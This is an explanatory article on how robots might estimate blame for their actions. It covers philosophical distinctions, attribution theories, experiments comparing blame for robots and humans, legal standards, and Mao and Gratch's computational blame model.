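# Blame reasoning in robots: using an estimate of blameworthiness to avoid harmful actions

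## What blame is and why a robot would estimate its own

A robot that reasons about blame uses software to estimate how much blame an action deserves, or how much blame people would attach to it. The robot can use the estimate when it picks an action, refuses an instruction or explains what it did. The software is called a *blame model*, and its output, which may be a category, a ranking or a number, is called a *blame estimate*.

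A robot could use such an estimate when every option might harm someone. For example, a hospital robot might be carrying urgent medicine to a ward. The short route runs along a corridor full of patients and visitors, and the robot could bump into one of them. It could take a longer route that avoids the crowd or wait for the corridor to clear, but either would delay the medicine, and the patient who needs it may suffer. Whichever option the robot chooses, a nurse or a visitor might blame it if someone is harmed.

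### Cause, responsibility, blameworthiness and blame

Suppose the robot takes the corridor, and a visitor who steps backwards out of a doorway falls over it. The robot was one of the causes of the fall, but that alone doesn't show that it deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) points out that when people say a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour, they mean only that it caused the damage. Some human acts are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* imagines somebody who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that this person deserves blame for the explosion.

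*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychology, lists causality, obligation, the capacity for moral decisions and deserving blame among the meanings of "responsibility", and reports that moral psychologists have almost stopped using the word. In the most useful sense here, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*, a person is responsible for an act that belongs to her closely enough that others can reasonably expect her to answer for it. She may have a good answer. Under the law, people are sometimes held responsible whatever their answer. In an example from Alicke (2000), a food-plant manager is legally responsible for tainted meat despite having carefully followed every safety precaution.

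An agent is blameworthy to the extent that it is at fault and deserves blame under some stated standard, whether or not anyone blames it. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), responsibility presupposes that the agent helped to cause the event, and it also depends on control, coercion and what the agent could foresee. Blame presupposes responsibility and also depends on any excuses or justifications. An agent that gives an excuse denies responsibility or claims less of it ("the sensor had failed without warning"), while an agent that gives a justification accepts responsibility and offers a good reason for what it did ("the patient could not wait").

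Blame is a judgement, sometimes expressed, that an agent is at fault for something bad. Being blamed depends on what other people do, so an agent can be blameworthy without being blamed, or the reverse. In *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, Brink and Nelkin (2024) note that blaming a blameworthy person may be counterproductive, or hypocritical if the critic has done the same thing. People also sometimes blame someone they know does not deserve it. Much blame stays private, and in *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish the private judgement from the public act of blaming, for which the blamer must be able to give grounds.

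For robots, the gap between being blamed and being blameworthy could be wide. Most philosophers reserve blameworthiness for agents that can reflect on what to do, reason about it and carry out a decision, and it is far from obvious that a delivery robot qualifies. Yet *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) cites experiments, some with imagined robots and one with a real one, in which participants readily blamed the robot.

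An act can also be wrong while its agent deserves little blame. Suppose the hospital bars robots from the corridor during visiting hours, but somebody has loaded last month's timetable into the robot. It drove in deliberately, and doing so broke a norm (a rule or shared expectation about what an agent should or should not do), but it could not have detected the mistake in the timetable. On Malle's account, people judge whether an act is wrong by looking at the act itself, whereas blame also depends on the agent: what it knew, why it acted, and whether it could and should have prevented the outcome. That is why people blame each other for accidents but seldom call them "wrong".

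The evidence for this separation is mixed. In several experiments, the outcome affected judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness. In two other studies, participants gave similar ratings whether the question used "wrong", "blame" or a word for what the rules forbid. Malle suspects the similarity came from the studies' design, since all the questions concerned acts already done and asked for ratings on a scale, even for judgments people normally make as yes or no.

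### Looking back and looking ahead

A robot choosing a route has only probabilities to go on, while someone judging the choice afterwards knows how it turned out. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) therefore bases blame on how likely the bad outcome was before the agent acted. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor who was too lazy to read the warning about patients with heart conditions may sincerely think a drug harmless. In both cases, the right probability is the one the agent should have had. By the same reasoning, calculating that a corridor was empty does not excuse a robot that ignored an available camera feed.

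Human observers let outcomes influence their judgements, which makes blame harder to predict. The robot has to anticipate a judgement that people will make later, when they know things its software does not. Asking people in advance may not be a reliable way to do this. Malle describes an experiment using the trolley dilemma, in which switching a runaway train to another track saves five people and kills one. When asked whether switching was permissible, 65% of participants said yes. A second group learned what the person at the switch had decided, and 49% of them called switching wrong. If "wrong" were simply the opposite of "permissible", that figure should have been about 35%. The experiment changed both the word and the timing of the judgement, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Still, a designer who asks hospital staff "may the robot do this?" should not assume that their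 answers predict how they will react after the robot has done it.

### Briggs's case for blame reasoning

In *Blame, What is it Good For?*, Gordon Briggs (2014), of the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, gives three reasons for putting blame reasoning into social robots. A robot that works with the same people for a long time has to adjust to what it learns about them from their failures. It has to avoid sounding as if it blames people when it does not mean to. It also has to anticipate when its own conduct will draw blame and damage a working relationship.

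Briggs illustrates the need to adjust to people with a delivery robot called Postie. Postie has too many parcels for one day, so it gives some to Bob, a helpful employee. That evening, someone complains that an urgent and valuable parcel has not arrived. According to Postie's logs, Bob had it. Briggs considers five explanations, along with the blame a typical model would assign to Bob and the lesson for Postie.

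| What happened | Likely blame | What to expect from Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob kept the parcel for himself | High | More dishonesty; avoid similar dealings and report the theft |
| Bob forgot it | Lower | He may forget any urgent request |
| The address was in a secure office that Bob could not enter | Perhaps lower still | Failure wherever he lacks access, success elsewhere |
| Bob left it with an employee who has a similar name | Lower | He needs to take more care with names |
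| Bob delivered it and somebody else took it | None | Nothing new |

The blame scores in the middle column are a poor guide to the right-hand column. Forgetting the parcel and misreading the name get roughly the same score, but forgetting casts doubt on every urgent errand, while misreading the name casts doubt on very little. Bob may get less blame for the secure office than for forgetting, yet it is the only case where Postie can be sure that he will fail again, at least on deliveries to places he cannot enter. Briggs says the models give a single score partly because researchers built them to reproduce how people rate blame, on a scale from minimal to maximal, after reading a short story about a transgression. He wants models that also estimate particular traits, such as forgetfulness.

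The worry about sounding accusatory is narrower but has some support. In one study that Briggs cites, listeners rated indirect requests like "This package has not been delivered to Building 23 yet" as ruder than direct orders, although the usual theory of politeness implies they should be gentler. The researchers suggested that such requests can come across as complaints.

For avoiding harmful actions, the relevant use of blame reasoning is predicting how much people would blame the robot itself. Briggs compares this to the way people manage the impression they make. Before acting, the robot would use a blame model to evaluate its options. The hospital robot would predict how staff and visitors would judge a collision in the corridor, a dose delayed by the detour, and a dose delayed because the robot stood still.

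As with Postie, the ward staff may decide after a slow detour that the robot is careful or that its delivery times are unreliable, and these two opinions lead to very different treatment the next day. One predicted score per option is enough to rank the options, but the designer can't tell from it which reputation the robot is earning. Briggs's own proposal does account for reputation, by counting the future cooperation a robot loses when people stop trusting it. He offers it as a fallback for situations without agreed rules and concedes that a robot guided only by the people around it would share their moral blind spots.

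### How this differs from rules and from minimising harm

A robot could instead follow a fixed list of forbidden acts. An engineer can check such a list line by line, and an operator can say where each rule came from. Briggs accepts that formal rules may suit extreme behaviour such as lethal force, where nearly everyone agrees on the principles. Everyday conduct is harder to write down. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), complained that the robots then entering society had no provision for moral behaviour beyond built-in safeguards such as avoiding collisions and following orders. In the hospital those two safeguards conflict, because avoiding collisions stops the robot in front of the crowd while following orders requires it to hurry. Adding "never deliver urgent medicine late" to the list would not help, because the robot may then have no permitted option. A blame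 estimate can still rank options that all break a rule, because blame comes in degrees and depends on the reasons for an action.

A robot can also rank its options by expected harm. It multiplies the badness of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the lowest total. An example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner shows how blameworthiness differs. If an agent leaves a lever alone, six people die. If the agent pulls it, five of them die anyway and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. Expected deaths are 6 in the first case and 5.2 in the second. An agent who leaves the lever alone bears some blame for the sixth death but none for the other five, which nothing could have prevented. Both methods favour pulling the lever, but only expected harm counts the five unavoidable deaths.

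Blame depends partly on what a person would have had to sacrifice to act differently. Suppose a man can save a stranger only by giving up his own life, and he does not. One person dies either way, so the number of deaths doesn't favor either choice. Most people would not blame him, because saving the stranger would have meant his own death.

This sensitivity to circumstances makes blame attractive as a guide, but it is also a danger. If observers tend to excuse a robot for standing still in a crowded corridor, a robot that minimises predicted blame may stand still while the patient gets worse. A model that only predicts what people will say has no protection against this, whereas a model of deserved blame has some because it would take into account whether the detour was open and how much sooner the medicine would have arrived.

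### From attribution theory to robot architectures

The concepts in today's blame models come from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people assign causes and responsibility for behaviour. Fritz Heider's 1958 work is an early landmark. Yu and colleagues summarise two later theories that much of the computing work draws on. In Kelly Shaver's 1985 theory, the observer first asks whether a human agent was involved, then whether the agent foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted freely, and finally whether a justification or an excuse lowers the blame. In Bernard Weiner's 1995 theory, the observer considers whether the cause lay in the person or the situation, whether the person could control it, and whether anything mitigates the responsibility. In 2014 Malle and colleagues added a branching order, in which people consider the agent's reasons if the act was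 intentional, and whether the agent could and should have prevented it if it was unintentional.

A sequence of questions like Shaver's is close to a program, and computer scientists have treated it as one. Emmett Tomai and Kenneth Forbus published a computational model of blame in 2007, and Wenji Mao and Jonathan Gratch published another in 2012. Both models include coercion, so a subordinate's blame depends on a superior's orders. A separate line of work started from the mathematics of causation. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined a degree of blame in 2004, using probabilities over possible causal situations. In 2018, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also took into account how burdensome the alternatives were.

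In *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) presented what they called a first attempt at building moral reasoning into a robot's control software. Blame motivated the design, but the system detects norm violations, and only some of them. When every available action would violate a norm, it consults an ethical reasoner. It also records what the robot did so that it can produce a justification afterwards.

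The newest work uses language models to judge blame. A 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, including Mao, compares such models' judgements of responsibility and blame with those of human experts. It looks inside the models for the factors of intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation, which come from the same psychological theories that Mao and Gratch's generation of programmers coded by hand.

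## Deciding whose judgement of blame the robot should use

A designer has to choose a standard of blame before building the model, because two standards can rank the same options differently. LaCroix (2026) similarly argues that nobody can say whether an AI system is aligned without saying for whom, how far and by what standard. The hospital robot's model could predict how much blame staff, patients and visitors would assign to an action. It could instead calculate how much blame the action deserves under a moral theory, or apply the tests a court would use.

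### Three standards and the data they need

A model that predicts how much blame observers will assign follows a descriptive standard. The main argument for this standard is Briggs's practical point that the robot needs these people's cooperation. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, add that even if people are wrong to blame machines, the habit may spread and acquire moral and legal weight. The data come from people like those on the ward, who read about or watch a robot's actions and rate how much blame it deserves. The designer can then test the model on new ratings, which is a more direct check than either of the other standards offers.

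Briggs concedes that the model also learns the observers' prejudices. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue in *Who is responsible?* that blame often follows power and social stereotypes. Their argument is philosophical but draws on other researchers' experiments. In one, male participants liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but did not like female robots that refused them. Liking is not the same as blame, but a model trained on reactions like these could predict more disapproval for a refusal in a woman's voice. Stedtler and Leventi also discuss Huckleberry Finn, who feels that turning in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, would be wrong, although the morality of his time demands it. A blame model fitted to Huck's neighbours would have steered him towards turning Jim in.

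A normative standard avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. The designer chooses a theory of what agents deserve blame for, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, and the model applies it. The model needs the probability of each outcome under each option, the cost of the alternatives, and a measure of how bad the outcomes are, but it doesn't need ratings. No experiment can show that the theory is correct, and anyone who rejects it, or the value it puts on a late dose, has a reason to reject the estimate.

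The legal standard comes with tests that courts already use. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that negligence under American law generally requires a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a close enough connection to the injury, and damages. The paper turns three of these into plain questions for people acting as jurors: would someone taking reasonable care have acted this way, would the harm have happened without the act, and was the harm foreseeable? A model following this standard needs statutes, past cases and the facts of the incident, and its answers will vary by jurisdiction.

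However, an AI system is not a legal person, so a court has to trace the fault to a company or a human being. The law also does not always require fault, as the case of the food-plant manager showed. For AI products released from 9 December 2026, the European Union applies strict liability, which means a victim need not prove negligence. A legal model would therefore be useful for predicting what the hospital might have to pay for, but the hospital could owe a large amount even where nobody did anything wrong.

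A designer also cannot get the legal answer by asking the public to think like jurors. Nguyen and colleagues trained 199 Americans in the three tests and gave each two cases in which generative AI had contributed to harm. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks on both cases, 36% gave the system some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Part of this may have come from participants increasing everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgements.

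### Blame for a robot or for a human in the same place

A designer who decides to predict observers must also choose whether the model predicts how people would blame a robot or how they would blame a person who did the same thing. Data about people are much easier to find, since psychologists have been collecting them for decades, but they are a good substitute only if observers blame robots and people alike.

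Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first comparison in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, using two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. They expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot and blamed it more than the human for failing to act. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, yet blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz found a similar difference in three further studies, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*.

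All of those participants seem to have been American, so Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the work in Japan. In the first experiment, 503 Japanese adults read about a runaway train carrying four miners. A repairman or a repair robot could switch the train to a side track, where it would kill one miner. The second experiment tested Japanese students and American adults with a more graphic story, in which saving the four meant opening a chute and dropping one worker to his death. Participants rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible.

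| What the agent did | Average blame for the robot | Average blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Switched the train (Japan) | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Did not switch it (Japan) | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Opened the chute (Japan and US) | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Did not open it (Japan and US) | 23.7 | 14.3 |

Participants blamed the robot and the human about equally for intervening, but blamed the robot more for holding back. In the second experiment, this gap was not statistically significant among the Americans alone, partly because there were fewer of them. It was clearer among participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had not opened it. In both countries, these participants gave the robot almost 17 more points of blame than the human. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a person would hesitate to kill, but find it harder to imagine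 why a robot would. If that is right, a nurse might sympathise with a porter who hangs back from a crowded corridor but not with a robot that does the same, and a model trained on data about porters would underestimate how much people blame the robot for waiting.

But a robot has to choose between its own options, so the relevant comparison is within the robot column. In both experiments people blamed the robot more for killing one than for letting four die. A robot that minimised average blame would have left the chute closed, although 52% of participants thought a robot was permitted to open it. Malle and Scheutz had found the opposite, with more blame for the robot's inaction than for its action. The ranking that a robot would act on has therefore changed between studies, although the gap in blame between robots and humans has been fairly consistent.

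The evidence that people hold robots to different norms is less clear. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the first of the 2015 experiments and found that 73.5% of participants permitted the robot to make the sacrifice and 65.4% permitted the human to. With 127 participants, that difference could easily be due to chance. In their own second experiment, Japanese participants were more permissive towards the robot (51% against 40%), but Americans were not. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz ran three studies with a national security dilemma and found that people applied the same norms to artificial agents and humans but blamed them to different degrees.

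The expectation that robots will save the greatest number may also apply in fewer cases than it seems. In most of these stories, the alternative is to do nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the agent had to rescue somebody. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern.

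A delivery robot will often be more likely to take a known risk than to face the rare choice of who dies, and two experiments with a story about a farm come closer to the first situation. In the first experiment, Stuart and Kneer told 513 Americans about a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The agent who used it was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Then either a dry season left many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. Participants thought the act about equally wrong whoever did it, and much worse if the agent knew. But when local people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed the robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did.

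Stuart and Kneer suspect that participants did not want to excuse the responsible humans once there were real victims. The evidence is thin, though. Only about 43 people read each of the 12 versions of the story, and the difference between the two outcomes was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). When the robot did not know about the pollution, the difference was not significant. A designer should want to see this result repeated before relying on it, because a model that learned it would estimate less blame for a collision that injures a visitor than for a near miss.

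The other farm experiment did not replicate this result. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 Americans about a robot that used fertiliser despite knowing there was a 20% chance it would pollute the groundwater. The outcome made no significant difference to how much people blamed the robot, but the robot's sophistication did. The simplest version had concepts such as "potato" and "yield" but no concepts of pollution or human health. A more advanced version had those concepts, could hold a conversation and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions. Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, which they blamed about equally.

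Yet they thought the act about equally wrong for all three robots. A delivery robot probably resembles the simplest version, so people may give it little blame for an act that they firmly believe it should not have done. A robot that considers only blame will treat that act as acceptable, so the designer should also collect ratings of wrongness. A robot's appearance may matter too. Stuart and Kneer describe a trolley experiment in which people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human, but put more blame on machines that looked less human for failing to save the larger number.

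Research on other kinds of accident does not settle which data to use. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers across the situations they tested. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people blamed the machine less when a human and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, asked 628 people about cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants gave more blame to agents that broke a norm than to agents that did not, and this effect was the same for humans and machines.

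This evidence suggests that data about humans can show which acts people will object to, but not how much they would blame a robot. These data are least reliable when the robot does nothing. To estimate the amount of blame, the designer needs ratings of the actual robot on the ward where it will work. Until those ratings exist, it would be sensible to run the model on both kinds of data and distrust any choice that depends on which kind is used.

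### Whether a robot can deserve blame

Many philosophers think people should not blame robots at all. *Robots to Blame?* (2020) argues that blaming a robot is morally wrong, and also irrational because robots do not meet the conditions that make blame and related attitudes, such as resentment, reasonable. Stuart and Kneer's summary of the main theories of blame shows why the charge of irrationality is plausible. On some theories, blaming someone means judging that they showed ill will, while on others it involves feeling indignant towards them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker holds that blame is mainly meant to make a wrongdoer feel sorry. It is hard to see how a delivery robot that knocks over a visitor could have ill will towards them or feel sorry afterwards.

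Altehenger and Menges, in *The point of blaming AI systems*, reply that blame serves several purposes and that some of them still apply to a machine. They limit the claim to systems that represent how things are, have goals, and act on both. They do not defend blaming these systems as retribution, partly because they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer and partly because blame probably cannot hurt a system that has no painful experiences. But blame can also change how its target behaves in future, even if the target does not suffer. They conclude that there is a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They insist that whether such systems *deserve* blame is a separate question. Their argument also requires blame to affect the machine's behaviour, either because the machine learns from it or because somebody reports the complaint to the engineers.

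*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) goes further and argues that some robots could be morally responsible. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents it. Breaking the promise was wrong regardless of the resentment, but the resentment stings, which gives the man another reason to behave better next time. To respond to blame in this way, he only has to be sensitive to disapproval, and his deeper moral reasons need not change. Gogoshin argues that if this limited kind of moral agency is enough for people to be morally responsible, it should also be enough for a robot that reliably follows the moral rules of its surroundings. Gogoshin accepts that this falls well short of moral autonomy, and thinks that conditioning people through blame may hinder their autonomy.

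The disagreement is about whether blame responds to what goes on in an agent's mind or only to how the agent behaves. If it responds to the mind, a robot could behave perfectly and still be the wrong sort of thing to blame. Gogoshin's best evidence is that people blame each other even though they can't observe each other's minds. But people infer intentions from behaviour and withdraw blame when they learn they inferred wrongly, which suggests they care about more than the behaviour.

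An engineer who wants to predict whether a nurse will blame the robot for a late dose can mostly leave this dispute open, because the prediction can be right even if her blame is irrational. The dispute still affects the data, because some observers take a side in it. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, 19% of the Japanese participants and 25% of the Americans who read about a robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement, for example by calling it just a machine or by pointing to its designers. The researchers excluded these people when they compared blame. A designer who includes them could misread their answers, because someone who gives the robot no blame may think the programmer is at fault, not that the robot did nothing wrong. The simplest remedy is to ask separately whether the robot should have acted as it did and who is at fault.

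The dispute is a bigger problem for a normative model, because if robots can't deserve blame, the correct estimate is zero for every action and can't help the robot choose between them. The designer can get around this by asking how blameworthy a person would be with the same information and options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation uses only probabilities, outcomes and costs, so it works equally well for a robot that deserves no blame. The result ranks the options without implying that the robot is guilty.

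The dispute matters most when the robot talks about blame. Kneer and Stuart warn that people may shift blame from a company to its robot if the robot seems sophisticated enough. In their experiment, people judged the company less reckless and its decision less wrong when it used a more sophisticated robot, although the drop in blame was not quite statistically significant. A robot that apologises as if it were at fault could encourage the same shift, so the hospital should not let it speak that way without also telling people who is responsible for the robot.

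### When observers disagree

Observers disagree widely about blame, and an average does not show this. Blame for the robot that left the chute closed averaged 23.7 with a standard deviation of 30, so many people must have given it almost no blame while others gave it a lot. The same person's judgement may also depend on who is being judged. Chen and Xie (2026) found that people may judge a human, an AI system in the same situation and the system's designers differently, and they ask whether any one account of aligned behaviour can reconcile these judgements.

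Collecting more ratings would make the average more precise, but it would not show that the robot ought to follow that average. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines three ways of giving AI systems values: pooling the opinions of a crowd, training on people's feedback, and training on a written set of principles. It argues that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of the three gives enough reason to think the system's answer is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it. A hospital that averages its nurses' and visitors' ratings has the same difficulty. If it surveys more nurses than visitors, the average will also give more weight to nurses' worries about late medicine than to visitors' risk of being knocked over.

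The designer should therefore keep a separate estimate for each group and check whether the groups rank the options differently. Often they won't. Nurses may blame the robot twice as much as visitors do for every kind of failure and still rank the failures in the same order, in which case the robot can use that ranking. If the rankings differ, the designer should find out why. Better information may end a disagreement about facts, such as how often the robot bumps into people. If the disagreement is about norms, such as whether a robot may put a visitor at some risk to save a patient ten minutes, somebody with authority over the ward should settle it in advance, after hearing from the people who would bear the risk, and publish the decision so that staff and visitors can challenge it.

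If the nurses' estimates favour the corridor, the visitors' favour the detour and no rule covers the situation because nobody foresaw it, the robot should ask a member of staff. Waiting for the answer also delays the medicine, so the robot should estimate the blame for waiting too.

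## Building a blame model from psychological theories of attribution

A designer can't survey people about every situation a robot might meet, but with a theory of how people arrive at blame, the designer can estimate how much observers will blame the robot in situations nobody has rated. Several psychological theories of attribution identify the factors people use to judge blame, called attribution variables. The main ones are causality, intention, foreknowledge and coercion. Some theories also give the order in which an observer considers them. Two teams of computer scientists have turned such theories into programs and compared the results with people's answers.

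### Three theories as procedures

Kelly Shaver's theory is the closest to a flow chart. Tomai and Forbus, in *Plenty of Blame to Go Around* (2007), describe it as a sequence of questions about a person involved in something bad:

1. Cause: did the person's act help to bring about the harm? The act need not have been enough by itself. It has to be a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough, even if other conditions could have produced the same harm.
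2. Intention: how deliberate was it? The answer lies on a scale from involuntary to fully intentional, and responsibility rises along the scale.
3. Coercion: if the person acted intentionally, did a threat or an authority limit their choices? If so, they are less responsible.
4. Appreciation of wrongness: could the person understand that the outcome was morally wrong? Someone who could not is still partly responsible but escapes blame.
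5. Foreknowledge: if the person did not intend the harm, did they know it would follow, or should they have known? Knowing brings more responsibility than failing to know, and intending the harm generally brings more than either.
6. Excuse or justification: an accepted excuse changes one of the earlier answers ("I didn't know" changes the fifth), while an accepted justification, such as self-defence, removes the blame.

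Suppose a visitor steps backwards and falls over the hospital robot. The robot's driving and the visitor's step were together enough to cause the fall, so the robot is a cause. It did not intend the fall, so coercion is irrelevant. But its camera showed a crowd, and it should have known that somebody might step out, so it has some responsibility. The urgency of the medicine might justify what it did.

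*Attributions of Responsibility* (Shaver, 1985) limits responsibility to events involving persons, so on a strict reading a robot could not be held responsible. A delivery robot would also fail the fourth question in the sequence, because it cannot understand that hurting a visitor is wrong. The designer therefore has to run the sequence as if the robot were a person, as with a normative model.

The sequence may also be a poor description of what observers do. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, points out that Shaver meant it to describe how people *should* assign blame. Shaver's observer assigns blame only after considering and rejecting any excuse or justification, but Guglielmo finds no evidence that real observers always wait for an excuse or justification before blaming someone.

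*Judgments of Responsibility* (Weiner, 1995) offers a looser theory based on control. People hold someone responsible for a bad outcome if that person could have controlled its cause. This judgement makes them angry or sympathetic, which leads them to retaliate or help. For example, people tend not to blame someone whose obesity comes from an illness, but they may if a change of diet would have counteracted it. Guglielmo objects that control is too broad a concept for distinguishing murder from manslaughter, since both killers could have acted differently. Guglielmo still thinks it explains judgements of unintentional harm well, and most of the harm a delivery robot might do is unintentional.

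In the path model of Malle and colleagues, people judge intentional and unintentional harm by different criteria. An observer first notices that something has violated a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent did it intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Good reasons reduce blame to a minimum, while selfish or vengeful ones increase it. If the event was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and then whether the agent had the capacity to, which means both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it.

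The nurse's judgment of the hospital robot could follow either path. If the robot entered the corridor during visiting hours on purpose, she would want to know why. If it bumped into a visitor by accident, she would ask whether it could have seen the visitor and stopped in time. She would probably take its obligation to avoid collisions for granted, as people do with drivers. Malle and colleagues expect observers to judge obligation first because doing so usually takes less information, often only the agent's role.

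Their own laboratory tested the order in several ways. Participants read about norm violations and could ask any questions before deciding who was to blame. They mostly asked about causes first, then about intention once they knew an agent was involved, and then about reasons if the act was intentional. If it was an accident, they asked many questions about prevention, but also about background details and other people who might have been involved. When the researchers instead offered particular kinds of information, participants were quickest to accept the kind the model predicted, even with only two seconds to decide.

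Another experiment made some participants switch from one path in the model to another. When told that "Eric broke Monica's arm", most participants assumed it was an accident. They then took longer to revise their blame if they learned Eric's reason for doing it than if they learned whether he could have prevented it. These results are good evidence for the order in which people look for information, but they don't provide the numbers a programmer would need. The model does not specify how much blame a bad reason or a missed precaution adds.

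### Mao and Gratch's program

*Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) describes a program that judges who is to blame for an outcome from what people did and what they said to each other. Mao and Gratch first used it in a military training system, where a student commands virtual soldiers who must react to bad decisions as real people would. The program uses most of Shaver's variables but, like Weiner's theory, does not require a strict order.

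The model starts from a plan that lists, for each action, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the effects, who performs the action and who has authority over it. Large actions break down into smaller ones, which are either steps that must all be performed or alternatives to choose from. Every effect that matters to somebody has a positive or negative value. In the hospital example, the robot would perform "deliver the medicine" by choosing between the corridor, the detour and waiting, and the nurse in charge would have authority over the action.

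The program then classifies each remark in the conversation as one of six acts: informing, requesting, ordering, accepting, rejecting or making a counter-proposal. It uses rules to infer from these acts what people know, want and intend, and each rule applies unless something contradicts it. If one person informs another of a fact, both now know it. A request shows what the speaker wants, while an order shows what the speaker intends and obliges a subordinate to carry it out. Subordinates who refuse do not intend the action, and those who propose something else want that instead.

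If a subordinate gives in to an order after showing reluctance, the program infers coercion. It also infers coercion, on weaker evidence, when a subordinate accepts an order without having shown any earlier intention to carry it out.

Other rules use the plan to infer which effects people intended. Someone who freely chooses an action must intend at least one of its effects. If that person knowingly rejected an alternative, and the chosen action has all of the alternative's effects plus some others, the person must have intended at least one of the others.

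The program also uses the plan to determine which effects were coerced. An order to take a specific action coerces the subordinate into all the effects of that action, but if the order leaves a choice, only the effects shared by every alternative are coerced. So if the nurse orders the robot down a crowded corridor, the program will attribute a collision to her. If she only tells it to deliver the medicine and it picks that corridor itself, the program will attribute the collision to the robot.

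Finally, the program looks for the person responsible, beginning with whoever performed the action that caused the harm. If a superior coerced that person into causing the harm, responsibility moves to the superior. The program repeats this check one level higher each time, until it finds no coercion or reaches the top of the plan. It assigns secondary responsibility to people whose actions helped make the harm possible.

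The main person's degree of responsibility is high if they intended the harm, low if they did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear. The program multiplies this degree by the value of the outcome to calculate blame. It assigns almost as much blame to a failed attempt as to a successful one. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* partly supports this choice, since the outcome had less effect on people's moral judgements when the agent had acted intentionally.

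### The two squads

One run of the training system shows the whole process. A lieutenant, played by the student, is taking troops to reinforce another unit when one of their vehicles seriously injures a boy. The lieutenant orders the sergeant, a virtual character, to send two squads ahead to the other unit. The sergeant warns that this would split the force and suggests sending one squad instead. The lieutenant repeats the order. Under protest, the sergeant orders a squad leader, Lopez, to send the two squads, and Lopez obeys. The other unit gets its support, but the force is split, which the sergeant considers a bad outcome.

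The program judges this from the sergeant's point of view and derives 13 beliefs from the conversation. The warning means that both the sergeant and the lieutenant know that sending two squads will split the force, and the counter-proposal means that both know about the one-squad option. The lieutenant repeats the order, which shows that he does not intend to send one squad. The sergeant objects and then accepts, which shows that the lieutenant coerced him. Lopez accepted an order without objecting, but nothing showed that he had intended the action beforehand, so the program infers that the sergeant coerced Lopez.

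The plan adds eight more beliefs. Two extend the coercion from the orders to splitting the force, because neither order left a way to avoid the split. Another is that the lieutenant intended the split.

The program can now work up the chain of command, starting with Lopez, who moved the squads. The sergeant coerced Lopez into splitting the force, so responsibility passes to the sergeant. The lieutenant coerced the sergeant, so it then passes to the lieutenant. The next action up is the mission to support the other unit, which the lieutenant both performs and authorises. The program finds no evidence that anyone coerced him, and it has reached the top of the plan. It gives him a high degree of responsibility because he intended the split.

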